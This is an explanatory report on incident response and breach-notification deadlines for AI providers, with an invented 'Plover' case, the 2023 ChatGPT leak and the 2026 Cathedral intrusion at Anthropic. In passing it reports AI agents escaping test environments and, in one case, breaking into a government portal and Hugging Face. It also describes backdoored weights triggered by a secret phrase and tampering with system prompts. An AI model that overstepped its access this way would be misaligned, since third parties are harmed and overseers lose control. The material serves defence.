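Even harmless episodes take time to check. If a company has 20,000 of them and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person. Nelson and colleagues recommend using software to filter large numbers of events and advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. But if 20 of the 20,000 episodes had reached an outsider's system and the filter caught 95% of those, it would miss one, and that victim would not be told.

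The filter should therefore first check whether the model reached someone else's system or data. A person should look at those cases immediately, while a failed escape from a test environment can wait for the researchers. Reports from outsiders need a separate queue, or an email like the one to Plover could sit behind thousands of test logs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

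### Severity levels and the times a provider can promise

Nelson and colleagues suggest rating incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker is and how easily the company can recover. When the data consists of transcripts, it is safer to assume they contain passwords and passport numbers until a search shows otherwise.

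A severity level is useful to outsiders if it comes with deadlines. A provider can promise to reply, assign a severity and send a first update within set times, because all three depend mainly on having staff on duty. It can't promise to find the root cause by a set time, because evidence may be missing, a supplier may be slow to answer, or the intruder may have covered their tracks. Microsoft also notes in its advice on AI incidents that an investigation of a model's behaviour may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating a single defect. A provider that promises a cause within five days will be tempted to guess, but it can promise to report what it knows about the cause by then, even if that is very little.

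For containment, a provider can't guarantee that it will remove an intruder within four hours, but it can guarantee that someone with the authority to shut systems down will have made a decision by then. Similarly, Microsoft's teams aim to reduce active harm within the first hour and spend the next 24 hours looking for related problems, but they set no time limit for the lasting fix.

The table below is an invented example for Plover. Its times are all measured from when the report arrives. Plover also promises a reply within 1 hour and a severity rating within 3 hours. These limits have to be the same for every report because nobody knows how serious a report is before reading it.

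| Level | Example | Decision on containment | First update | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider has many customers' data or a working API key, or may still have access | 4 hours | 8 hours | Every 24 hours |
| High | An intruder reached an internal system, with no sign that they took customer data | 8 hours | 24 hours | Every 3 days |
| Medium | An intruder took over one user's chat account | 24 hours | 2 days | Weekly |
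| Low | An attack failed | 5 days | 10 days | Every 2 weeks |

With these targets in place, Plover's week would have gone differently from Monday morning on.

| Time | Hours since the report | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | 0 | The finder's email arrives | |
| Monday, 09:40 | 0.7 | The engineer on duty replies and asks for a few lines of transcript | Reply within 1 hour |
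| Monday, 11:30 | 2.5 | The engineer finds the same lines in Plover's records and rates the incident Critical | Severity within 3 hours |
| Monday, 12:30 | 3.5 | The incident lead copies the access logs and suspends the analytics firm's account, the only outside account that can open those transcripts | Containment decision within 4 hours |
| Monday, 16:30 | 7.5 | Plover tells the finder and the travel agency that the transcripts are genuine and that it doesn't know how many are gone | First update within 8 hours |
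| Tuesday, 10:00 | 25 | Server logs show that someone copied 40,000 transcripts on Saturday | None |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | 31 | Plover sends a second update with the number | Update within 24 hours of the last |
| The next Monday, 09:00 | 168 | The analytics firm works out how the thief got its password | None |

In this version of the week, the intruder loses access three and a half hours after the finder writes, instead of 57 hours as in the original. Plover also becomes aware of the breach earlier. Its lawyers should probably date that awareness to 11:30 on Monday, because a stranger having genuine transcripts leaves little doubt that there has been a breach. Any legal deadline that runs from awareness would start then too.

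The drawback of promising a reply within an hour is that the provider must pay someone to be on call, even on a Sunday night. A small provider might do better to promise a reply within four hours and always keep to it, since customers can't plan around a one-hour promise that it breaks at weekends.

Microsoft advises teams to escalate when in doubt, because a late escalation can do much more harm than an unnecessary one. This works when alerts are rare, but if a team rates thousands of episodes Critical just in case, nobody can use the rating to decide what to do first. Plover can limit this problem by starting with a high rating only when the report involves someone else's data, and lowering it once the facts allow.

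### Containing the damage and keeping the evidence

Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies, which are exact copies for investigators, before containing the incident. Plover can easily follow both pieces of advice, because copying the access logs takes minutes and suspending an account doesn't erase its history.

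Containing an incident can destroy evidence of it. For chatbots that remember earlier conversations, the Coalition's list of containment measures includes purging the conversation history. If an attacker had hidden instructions in that history, purging it would remove both the instructions and the proof that they existed. A team should copy the evidence first if it can do so in minutes. If copying would take hours and data is still leaving, the team should cut the connection and accept the loss of evidence.

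Some companies let an intruder continue inside an isolated environment so they can watch what the intruder does. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department first, because the intruder may break into other systems while the company watches. An AI company would have trouble justifying the practice to the people whose chats were at risk, unless the environment contained only fake data.

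Containment can also do more damage than the attack. Saul gives examples from AWS customers: stopping an AI agent partway through a task can corrupt the data it was working on, and going back to an earlier model version can break services that depend on the newer one. Saul recommends working out beforehand how each shutdown would harm the business and who may accept that harm. Plover would lose a few charts by suspending the analytics firm, but switching off its whole API would stop the travel agency taking bookings through the chatbot. An engineer alone at night shouldn't have to decide whether that is worth it.

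Investigators have to examine the stolen transcripts to find out whom to warn, which exposes users' private messages to more strangers. Plover can reduce this exposure by having software search for patterns such as passport numbers and API keys, so that people read only the matches. Such a search will miss a user's account of an illness, so it can't show that the remaining transcripts are harmless. The copies Plover keeps as evidence also need encryption and a deletion date, because they would be as useful to a thief as the originals.

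The Coalition recommends preserving the model's original output, because running the same prompts again generally gives a different answer each time.

### When there are no transcripts

Some business customers insist on zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the provider then analyses prompts and responses and discards them. This leaves no archive to steal, but if someone uses such a customer's stolen API key, investigators have no record of what the intruder asked or what the model answered. If the provider still keeps basic usage data, it can tell the customer when the key was used and how much text passed through, but not what the text said. Microsoft recommends deciding how to balance privacy and the need for evidence before an incident occurs.

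One compromise is to let the customer keep the logs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened such a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a public beta in November 2026. The activity data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a similar system in August. That system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses.

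Both companies designed these systems to detect misuse of their models, but the systems would also affect the investigation of a break-in. The customer would hold the evidence, and the provider would have to ask for it, possibly at night. Their contract should therefore name a person to call and set a deadline for handing over logs.

### Removing the intruder

Suspending the analytics firm's account blocks one way in, and Plover then has to look for others. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that checks only the systems it knows the intruder targeted may leave the intruder active in other systems.

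Many of the credentials for an AI service belong to programs rather than people. Saul finds that these credentials, which include API keys, service accounts and access tokens, are often missing from the lists that incident teams work from. If an unlisted credential is stolen, the team can't tell what it gives access to, how to cancel it or what will stop working when they do. Cancelling stolen keys may not be enough, because an intruder with sufficient access can create new ones, so Plover should check every key issued since Saturday.

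Connectors, which link a chatbot to another service such as a user's mailbox, need particular care because they use a token that works without the user's password. A user who changes that password after a breach may assume the danger is over while the stolen token still works. Plover can cancel the tokens and tell users they will have to reconnect. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to reset tokens, reduce the access they give, and rehearse for a compromised connector.

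Mass cancellation also disrupts customers. When Plover cancels the travel agency's API key, the agency's chatbot stops working until someone installs a new key. Plover should still immediately cancel any key that a thief definitely has, because charges can mount quickly. If a key only may have been exposed, a few hours' notice would let the customer switch without an interruption.

An intruder who could read files may also have been able to change them. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, is a tempting target because one added line could make the chatbot ask users for their card numbers. Altered weights are harder to spot. The Coalition describes backdoors that leave a model behaving normally until a secret phrase appears in its input, then make it treat harmful content as safe.

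Engineers can check for both by comparing a file's current hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with one taken before the intrusion and stored where the intruder couldn't reach it. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has altered the finished model, but it doesn't rule out tampering with the training data before the model was made. If a provider trains on users' chats, an intruder's messages could also end up in the training data for the next version, so the Coalition recommends tracking which user inputs go into training. AWS also advises looking for changes to logging, guardrails and application code, and for any AI agents that somebody has added.

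### Recovery and review

Recovery means restoring systems from copies known to be clean. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking those copies for signs of compromise first, because a backup made after a break-in would include any changes the intruder had already made. The Isle of Man centre suggests turning AI features back on gradually, with tighter controls.

How much testing a fix needs depends on what went wrong. If the cause was a stolen password, one failed login with the old password shows that it no longer works. If an attacker manipulated the model with a prompt, the same prompt might fail once and still succeed later, so Microsoft recommends a period of monitoring after each stage of the repair.

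Nelson and colleagues advise using set criteria to declare the end of recovery, then completing a report on the incident, the response and the lessons. The Coalition recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident and focusing on faults in the system rather than blame. An engineer who expects punishment is less likely to mention that she ignored the first alert, and without that detail the public timeline will be wrong.

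### The ChatGPT exposure of March 2023

OpenAI went through most of these stages in public in March 2023, after a fault in ChatGPT, rather than an intruder, exposed some users' data to other users.

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid checking the main database for every request. They reached it through a pool of shared connections. In a technical account, OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, the open-source software that managed those connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection, perhaps for a different user, could then receive it. The leftover data was usually the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and one user saw another's information.

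At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from strangers' chat histories, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day. It later restored the service, and then all but a few hours of the chat histories.

OpenAI found only on deeper investigation that the fault might also have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that Monday. The data included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. Another subscriber could have seen it on the subscription management page or in a misdirected confirmation email. A notice about chat titles sent on Monday would have been honest but would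 have omitted the payment information, which was the most sensitive data involved.

OpenAI published its account within the week. By then it had contacted the affected subscribers, sent a patch to the software's maintainers and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it. The account is unusually clear about the mechanism, but OpenAI gave only the percentage of subscribers affected, not the number. It also gave the time the exposure began but not when it first noticed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met a reporting deadline that started when it became aware of the incident. OpenAI said that some exposure before 20 March was possible, although it had confirmed none. It had since improved its logging to "fully confirm it has stopped", which suggests that the earlier logs weren't good enough to confirm this.

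The leak affected 687 users in South Korea, according to the country's data protection regulator, the PIPC. In July 2023 the PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, or about $3,000 according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023). The fine was for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of discovering it, although a headline in Telangana Today's *South Korea* (2023) gave the reason as exposing personal information. As The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports, the regulator decided that OpenAI had not neglected the precautions generally expected of it, since the bug was previously unknown, and imposed no penalty for poor security.

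In a later case, the PIPC applied a 72-hour limit to the retailer GS Retail. The company had reported its breach but failed to report in time that the leak affected a further 1,599 people. A company in OpenAI's position, which discovers a second kind of exposure after the first, could make the same mistake.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, went much further. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, citing the exposure along with concerns about training data, transparency and age checks. It lifted the ban in April on conditions. In November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and order it to run a six-month public information campaign, and it announced the decision in December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described this as the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, the EU's data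 protection law. The fine covered several violations the Garante found, including failure to report the March exposure, so nobody can say how much of it was for the missing report.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the court decided only that the Garante had lacked jurisdiction. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the annulment, said that the ruling overturned the decision's "substance", but the court's full reasoning, published in May, doesn't support that.

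Under the GDPR, a company answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main European office for data processing that crosses borders. OpenAI had no European office at the time of the exposure. It set up an Irish company four days later, and the Irish regulator recognised that company as OpenAI's European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante, Italy's regulator, argued that this change didn't affect violations that were already over. The court disagreed and found that the case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante's approach would require judges to examine the violations just to decide who was allowed to investigate them.

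The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law by not reporting the exposure in Italy. The Irish regulator could, in principle, still take up that question. Without the Italian fine, the two regulators' penalties total about $3,000.

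## How soon must regulators and affected people be told of a data breach?

South Korea has since dropped the 24-hour limit that OpenAI missed in 2023. Companies there now have 72 hours to report a leak, according to reporters at the news site iNews24, 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*. The GDPR sets the same limit in the EU. Elsewhere the limits range from one hour to 30 days or more, so a provider with customers around the world can face several deadlines after a single breach.

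The deadlines also start at different points, which matters in a case now before the Korean regulator, the PIPC. Anthropic reported a leak of Korean customers' data 21 days after discovering the intrusion that caused the leak. Whether the report was late depends on what Anthropic had to know before the 72-hour period began.

### The deadlines in December 2026

The table covers general laws on data breaches and cybersecurity. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important industries, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is an EU regulation on the security of digital products. CIRCIA is a US law for critical infrastructure, such as power and communications. CERT-In is India's national computer emergency response team. Where an EU law gives two figures for the maximum fine, the higher one applies.

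| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller becomes aware of a data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The breach is likely to put people at high risk | Affected people | Without undue delay | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
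| NIS2 | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | National authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" companies |
| CRA, since 11 September 2026 | The manufacturer becomes aware of a severe incident affecting its product, or of a vulnerability that attackers are using | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report later | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, from December 2027 |
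| US securities rule | A listed company decides that an incident is material to investors | The public, through a stock market filing | 4 business days | Varies by case |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | The company reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred, or pays a ransom | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom | No set fine; subpoena and court action |
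| California | The company discovers a breach of certain kinds of personal data | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days for residents, then 15 more for the attorney general | Damages |
| New York | The company discovers a breach of certain kinds of personal data | Affected residents and state agencies | 30 days for residents | $20 per missing notice, up to $250,000 |
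| South Korea, report | The company learns of a leak that meets set criteria | The PIPC or the state internet agency | 72 hours | 30 million won |
| South Korea, notice | The company learns of a leak, or of a possible leak as the law defines it | Affected people | 72 hours | 30 million won |
| India, CERT-In | The company notices an incident, or someone points it out | CERT-In | 6 hours | A year in prison and 10 million rupees |
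| India, data protection act, due in May 2027 | The company becomes aware of a data breach | Data protection board and affected people | Without delay, with details to the board in 72 hours | 2 billion rupees |
| China, personal information law | A leak has occurred or may have occurred | Authorities and affected people | Immediately | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| China, incident reporting measures | The company discovers a large incident, such as a leak of over a million people's data | Cyberspace authorities | 4 hours, or 1 for critical infrastructure | Depends on the law broken |

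Not every AI provider has to meet every deadline in the table. The GDPR applies to any company that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A provider is normally the controller of its customers' account details, because it decides to use them for billing and sales. It is often only a processor of business customers' chats, so its first duty after a breach is to tell the customer.

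NIS2 is harder to apply because its list of industries doesn't name AI models. It does cover cloud computing services of medium size or larger, and a company that sells access to models through an API probably counts as one. The CRA covers software that people install, so it would apply to a chatbot's desktop app and the servers the app needs to work. It mostly doesn't cover a service that people use only in a browser. The CRA's article on fines takes effect 15 months after the reporting duty, so a company that fails to report in the meantime may escape a fine under that act.

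In the United States, the rules depend on who owns the company, whom it sells to and what the intruder took. The securities rule applies to companies with listed shares, such as Microsoft. The state laws generally cover a name combined with something like a Social Security or bank account number, or a login and its password. A provider therefore has to search stolen chat transcripts for such data before it knows which state laws apply.

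CIRCIA doesn't yet bind anyone. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the detailed rule. The agency sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November. Many commenters on the draft asked for a narrower scope, so it is not yet certain which AI companies the rule will cover. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other organisations can do so voluntarily.

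Separate rules may apply to some AI companies because of their government contracts. Federal contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information will have to report breaches within 72 hours under rules that were close to final in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026).

India's six-hour reporting deadline is the strictest that an ordinary provider is likely to face. CERT-In issued it in 2022 with a list of reportable events that includes suspicious activity affecting AI systems. China's four-hour deadline is shorter but applies only to large incidents.

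### What the EU has and hasn't changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would relax the GDPR's reporting rule. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. They would file reports through a single entry point run by ENISA. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the entry point would pass the relevant parts of one report to each authority that needed them under the GDPR, NIS2 and other laws.

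None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 the deadline is still 72 hours and there is no single place to report a data breach. The EU's data protection authorities supported the longer deadline and the higher threshold in February 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*). In June they adopted a common template for breach reports and opened it for consultation. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they want an entry point in each country instead of one for the whole EU, and negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. On 3 November no obligation had changed (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), and on 23 November the Commission was still working on the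 changes (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026).

A single entry point could reduce duplicate reporting. Slides on the website of the Council of the EU describe companies reporting the same event to different authorities in different countries, using different templates. This may discourage reporting and takes up staff time that could go into stopping the attack. A company with no European office has the most to file, because the GDPR requires it to report to the authority of each country where affected people live. OpenAI was in that position during the ChatGPT exposure of March 2023. Such a company would benefit less from an entry point in each country than from one for the whole EU, unless the countries also agreed to forward reports to each other.

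Tim Hickman, a lawyer at White & Case (2026), expects even the Commission's version to have a limited effect. Many businesses also have duties under laws that the entry point wouldn't cover, and a business that files once could still face proceedings in several countries over the same facts.

The extra day in the Commission's proposal would make little difference, giving Plover until Friday instead of Thursday. The higher threshold matters much more. At present a company reports most breaches to the regulator, which can order it to warn the people affected if the company has underestimated the danger. Under the proposal, a company that wrongly rated a breach as less than high risk would tell neither the regulator nor the public, so nobody could correct the mistake. But regulators now receive many reports of misdirected emails and other small mistakes, which take time away from serious breaches.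 A short monthly list of the breaches a company had rated as low risk would let the regulator check the company's judgment without a full report on each.

### Suspicion, certainty and awareness

Most of these deadlines run from when an organization becomes aware of the breach. In guidelines it updated in 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

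A company may be sure that an intruder got into a server without knowing whether the server held personal data. Under that definition, it has an incident but is not yet aware of a data breach, and the Board allows it a short investigation to find out. If a customer instead sends the company proof that he has received another customer's records by mistake, no investigation is needed, and the company is aware of the breach as soon as it reads the message.

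Other laws set a lower or higher threshold. The table applies five of them to the faster version of Plover's week, in which the finder's email arrived at 09:00 on Monday and the engineer matched the stolen transcripts with Plover's records at 11:30. It assumes that Plover is a listed company and that CIRCIA is in force and covers the company.

| Law | What Plover has to know or decide | When it does | Deadline |
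|---|---|---|---|
| India, CERT-In | Someone has pointed out an incident | Monday, 09:00 | Monday, 15:00 |
| GDPR | A breach has occurred, with reasonable certainty | Monday, 11:30 | Thursday, 11:30 |
| CIRCIA | A serious incident has occurred, by reasonable belief | Monday, 11:30 | Thursday, 11:30 |
| US securities rule | The incident is material to investors | Wednesday, when managers meet | The next Tuesday |
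| California | A breach has occurred | Monday | 30 days later |

At three o'clock on Monday, Plover would know that the transcripts were genuine but not how many the thief had or how the thief got them. A report then could still help CERT-In warn other companies about the forum where the transcripts were for sale. But a company that reports every suspicion will send many false alarms, which the authority then has to read. The GDPR's standard avoids most of these false alarms, but it gives a company some reason to investigate slowly.

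Regulators can count the deadline from when a company should have known of a breach, so internal delays don't necessarily extend it. In December 2020 the Irish data protection authority fined Twitter's European company €450,000 over its handling of a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. An outsider had reported the bug through Twitter's bug bounty on 26 December 2018. Lawyers at the American parent company decided on 3 January to treat it as an incident, but by mistake nobody told the data protection officer until 7 January. The European company reported the breach the next day and argued that it had only just become aware of it. The Irish authority decided that it should have known by 3 January at the latest, so the report was late.

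The US securities rule has a similar safeguard. The four business days start only when a company decides that an incident is material, but it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Postponing the meeting at which directors would decide can itself be a violation.

### Reporting before the facts are in

Under the GDPR, incomplete information is a weak reason for delaying a breach report, though companies often give it. The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what the company is doing about it, and name someone the authority can contact. The numbers of people and records affected can be approximate, and the company can send missing information later in phases. If it misses the 72-hour deadline, it must explain why.

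NIS2 and the CRA require reporting in phases. The 24-hour warning covers little more than the fact that an incident has happened and whether it looks malicious. The 72-hour report adds an initial assessment of its severity, and the final report covers the cause and the repair. This schedule addresses most of the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines force companies to name a root cause before they know it.

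The Data Protection Board also promises that a company won't be penalised for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. But lawyers worry that a regulator will hold a company to its first guess, and an early report may leak to the press while the intruder is still in the company's systems. A company can reduce the first risk by labelling each statement as confirmed or suspected. For its first report, Plover could largely reuse its Monday update to the travel agency, adding that it has suspended the analytics firm's account and will write again on Thursday.

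### When the people affected have to hear

The GDPR requires a company to tell individuals about a breach only if it is likely to put them at high risk, which is a higher threshold than for telling the authority. The risk depends on how sensitive the data is, how easily someone could identify the people in it, and who has it now. The theft of a list of newsletter subscribers would probably not meet this threshold, but the theft of a transcript in which a user describes an illness probably would.

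There are three exceptions. A company needn't write to people if the data was encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise, such as cancelling a stolen access token before anyone used it. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The third exception suits a case like Notion's, where most of the stolen transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

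Affected people must be told "without undue delay", with no fixed limit in hours. This can mean much sooner than 72 hours. The notice is meant to let people protect themselves, and someone whose API key has been stolen needs to know the same day.

In South Korea, a company must notify both the authority and the people affected within 72 hours of any leak of personal data, whether or not the risk is high. The duty also covers some cases where a leak is only possible, as 서 and 최 explain. In China, a company can skip notifying individuals if its countermeasures have effectively prevented harm, though the authorities can overrule that decision.

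Neither approach is clearly better. People who are warned about every minor leak tend to stop reading the warnings. But a company that decides for itself whether a risk is high has an interest in deciding that it is low, and it usually knows less than its customers do about what they typed or who might want to deceive them. A provider could reasonably use the Korean rule for business customers, who have staff to read such notices, and the European one for the general public.

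### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral is a small American security company. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded it a few months before these events. It was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find.

On 8 October 2026, Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways in. The agents exploited ordinary software from other vendors that Anthropic used for administration, sales, human resources and IT, and did not attack Anthropic's model, Claude.

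| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Cathedral enters the systems | −2 |
| 10 October | Anthropic notices and cuts off access | 0 |
| 26 October | Cathedral goes public and the press reports the intrusion | 16 |
| 31 October | Anthropic reports a leak to the PIPC | 21 |
| 7 November | Anthropic notifies business customers in Korea and elsewhere | 28 |
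| 10 November | The PIPC opens a formal inquiry | 31 |

The Korean data came from Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations. 서 and 최 report in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고* (2026) that it included names, email addresses, account and organisation IDs, subscription tiers, and usage and spending figures, and that about 100 business accounts were leaked. 최 (2026) later explains in *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'* that this figure is the number of companies affected. The number of accounts could be much higher, because one company can have many users. Samsung SDS, for example, provides Claude Enterprise to 70,000 employees at Samsung companies. It would not confirm whether the leak affected it.

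In a draft report, Cathedral says it obtained a wider range of data: employees' pay, job offers, meeting transcripts, internal communications, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached what Chowdhary calls "a limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. The two accounts are compatible, since everything on Cathedral's list could plausibly have been in the systems Anthropic named.

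The companies disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, in particular by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Anthropic also says that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. These claims are hard for outsiders to judge without comparing the logs with the programme's rules.

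Anthropic obtained written confirmation that Cathedral had deleted the data and would not use it again. It acknowledged that it needed to improve further and promised to keep strengthening the security and monitoring of third-party software. Anthropic did not answer when iNews24 asked about the timing of its report.

### Was Anthropic late?

Anthropic contained the intrusion quickly, on the day it noticed. The question is whether it then waited too long to tell anyone.

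The duty to report to the PIPC begins when a company knows of a leak, which may be later than when it notices an intruder. The iNews24 reporters count the 72 hours from 10 October, when Anthropic discovered the intrusion, based on the date it gave in an email to customers. On that reading, the deadline would have been 13 October, making the report to the PIPC 18 days late and the notices to customers 25 days late.

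On the other reading, the notification period began only when Anthropic confirmed that someone had taken personal data. Confirming this could reasonably have taken a while. On 10 October Anthropic may have seen what looked like an approved researcher going too far, cut off the access, and accepted an assurance that little data was involved. If Cathedral hid some of its activity, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic would have had to reconstruct that activity from the logs of several outside vendors' products. Researchers in such programmes also often see some real data while proving that a flaw exists, and companies might stop inviting them if every such case had to be reported to a regulator.

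But for the report of 31 October to be on time under this reading, Anthropic must have become reasonably certain no earlier than 28 October, 18 days after it discovered the intrusion. On 26 October, it was already confirming to the press that Cathedral had reached its sales systems, and sales systems nearly always hold customers' names and email addresses. If that was enough for reasonable certainty, the deadline was 29 October at the latest, and Anthropic missed it by two days.

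The notices to customers are even harder to defend. By 31 October Anthropic knew enough to report a leak to the PIPC. Even if the 72-hour limit for telling customers started only then, it ended on 3 November, and the notices of 7 November seem to have been four days late. Korean law allows a delay for urgent work to stop a leak from spreading, but Anthropic had shut Cathedral out four weeks earlier. The rule on possible leaks might also move the start of the 72 hours back towards 10 October, depending on whether what Anthropic knew that day met the legal definition of a possible leak.

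Anthropic could also argue that the leak was too small to report. Korea's enforcement decree requires a report when a leak affects at least 1,000 people or involves especially sensitive data, and this leak, which involved about 100 accounts, might not meet either condition. But the decree also requires a report when a leak of any size results from illegal access from outside. Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral broke the rules makes it harder to deny that the access was illegal, since access within the rules would have been authorised.

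The other defence is that the data was deleted. Under the decree, as revised in 2023, a company needn't report a leak if it has identified how the data got out and has recovered or deleted it, so that harm has become much less likely. Cathedral's written confirmation might satisfy this, but Anthropic would be asking the PIPC to trust a company that Anthropic itself accuses of concealing what it did. Anthropic did report in the end, which suggests that it didn't want to rely on this exception, or had stopped relying on it.

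On the evidence so far, Anthropic was probably late in reporting the breach to regulators and almost certainly late in notifying the people affected. It could have avoided most of the argument by provisionally reporting on 13 October that a researcher had entered its sales systems and that it was checking for customers' data.

The delay may have done little harm if Cathedral did delete everything, but customers couldn't know that for four weeks. Someone with a company's contacts, subscription tier and monthly spending could write a convincing fake invoice. An employee of another Korean company that uses Claude Enterprise told 최 that businesses needed to check their defences against phishing emails.

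The leaked names, email addresses and spending figures would not trigger the breach laws of most US states, because they include no passwords or official identity numbers. If the leak included European contacts, the GDPR would have required Anthropic to report it to an authority unless it could show that a risk to those people was unlikely. Anthropic would probably not have had to notify them individually. Under the Commission's proposed threshold, it would probably not have had to report the leak to an authority either.

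The PIPC's inquiry covers how the intrusion happened, how much data leaked and whether Anthropic broke the law, according to *개보위, 앤트로픽 개인정보 유출 사고 정식 조사 착수* (안 and 서, 2026). The PIPC has not announced a decision. It fined OpenAI about four months after the March 2023 exposure.

A late report and late notices could cost Anthropic up to 30 million won each, or 60 million in total. That is nearly 17 times OpenAI's fine but still trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Korean law allows far larger penalties for poor security. In August 2025 the PIPC fined the phone company SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a huge leak of customer data, with a separate penalty of only 9.6 million won in a case that also involved late notices. Findings about a company's security could therefore be a much greater financial risk than findings about its timing.

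## What do laws written for AI add?

The laws that may apply to Anthropic's leak protect personal data, and they cover banks and retailers as well as AI companies. The EU and three US states have also passed laws specifically for developers of the most advanced AI models, which separately require them to report incidents.

Laws written for AI add little when somebody breaks into an AI service. The California, New York and Illinois laws don't require a developer to report the theft of customers' chats, and they require it to report the theft of an entire model only if people are hurt. The EU's rules do cover the theft of a model. Lawmakers were mostly worried that a model would itself cause a disaster. But when OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and then into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, none of the four laws required OpenAI to tell the victims.

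### What the four laws require

Of the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only California's has reporting duties in force as of December 2026. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then replaced most of the text through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The official version of its reporting rules, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

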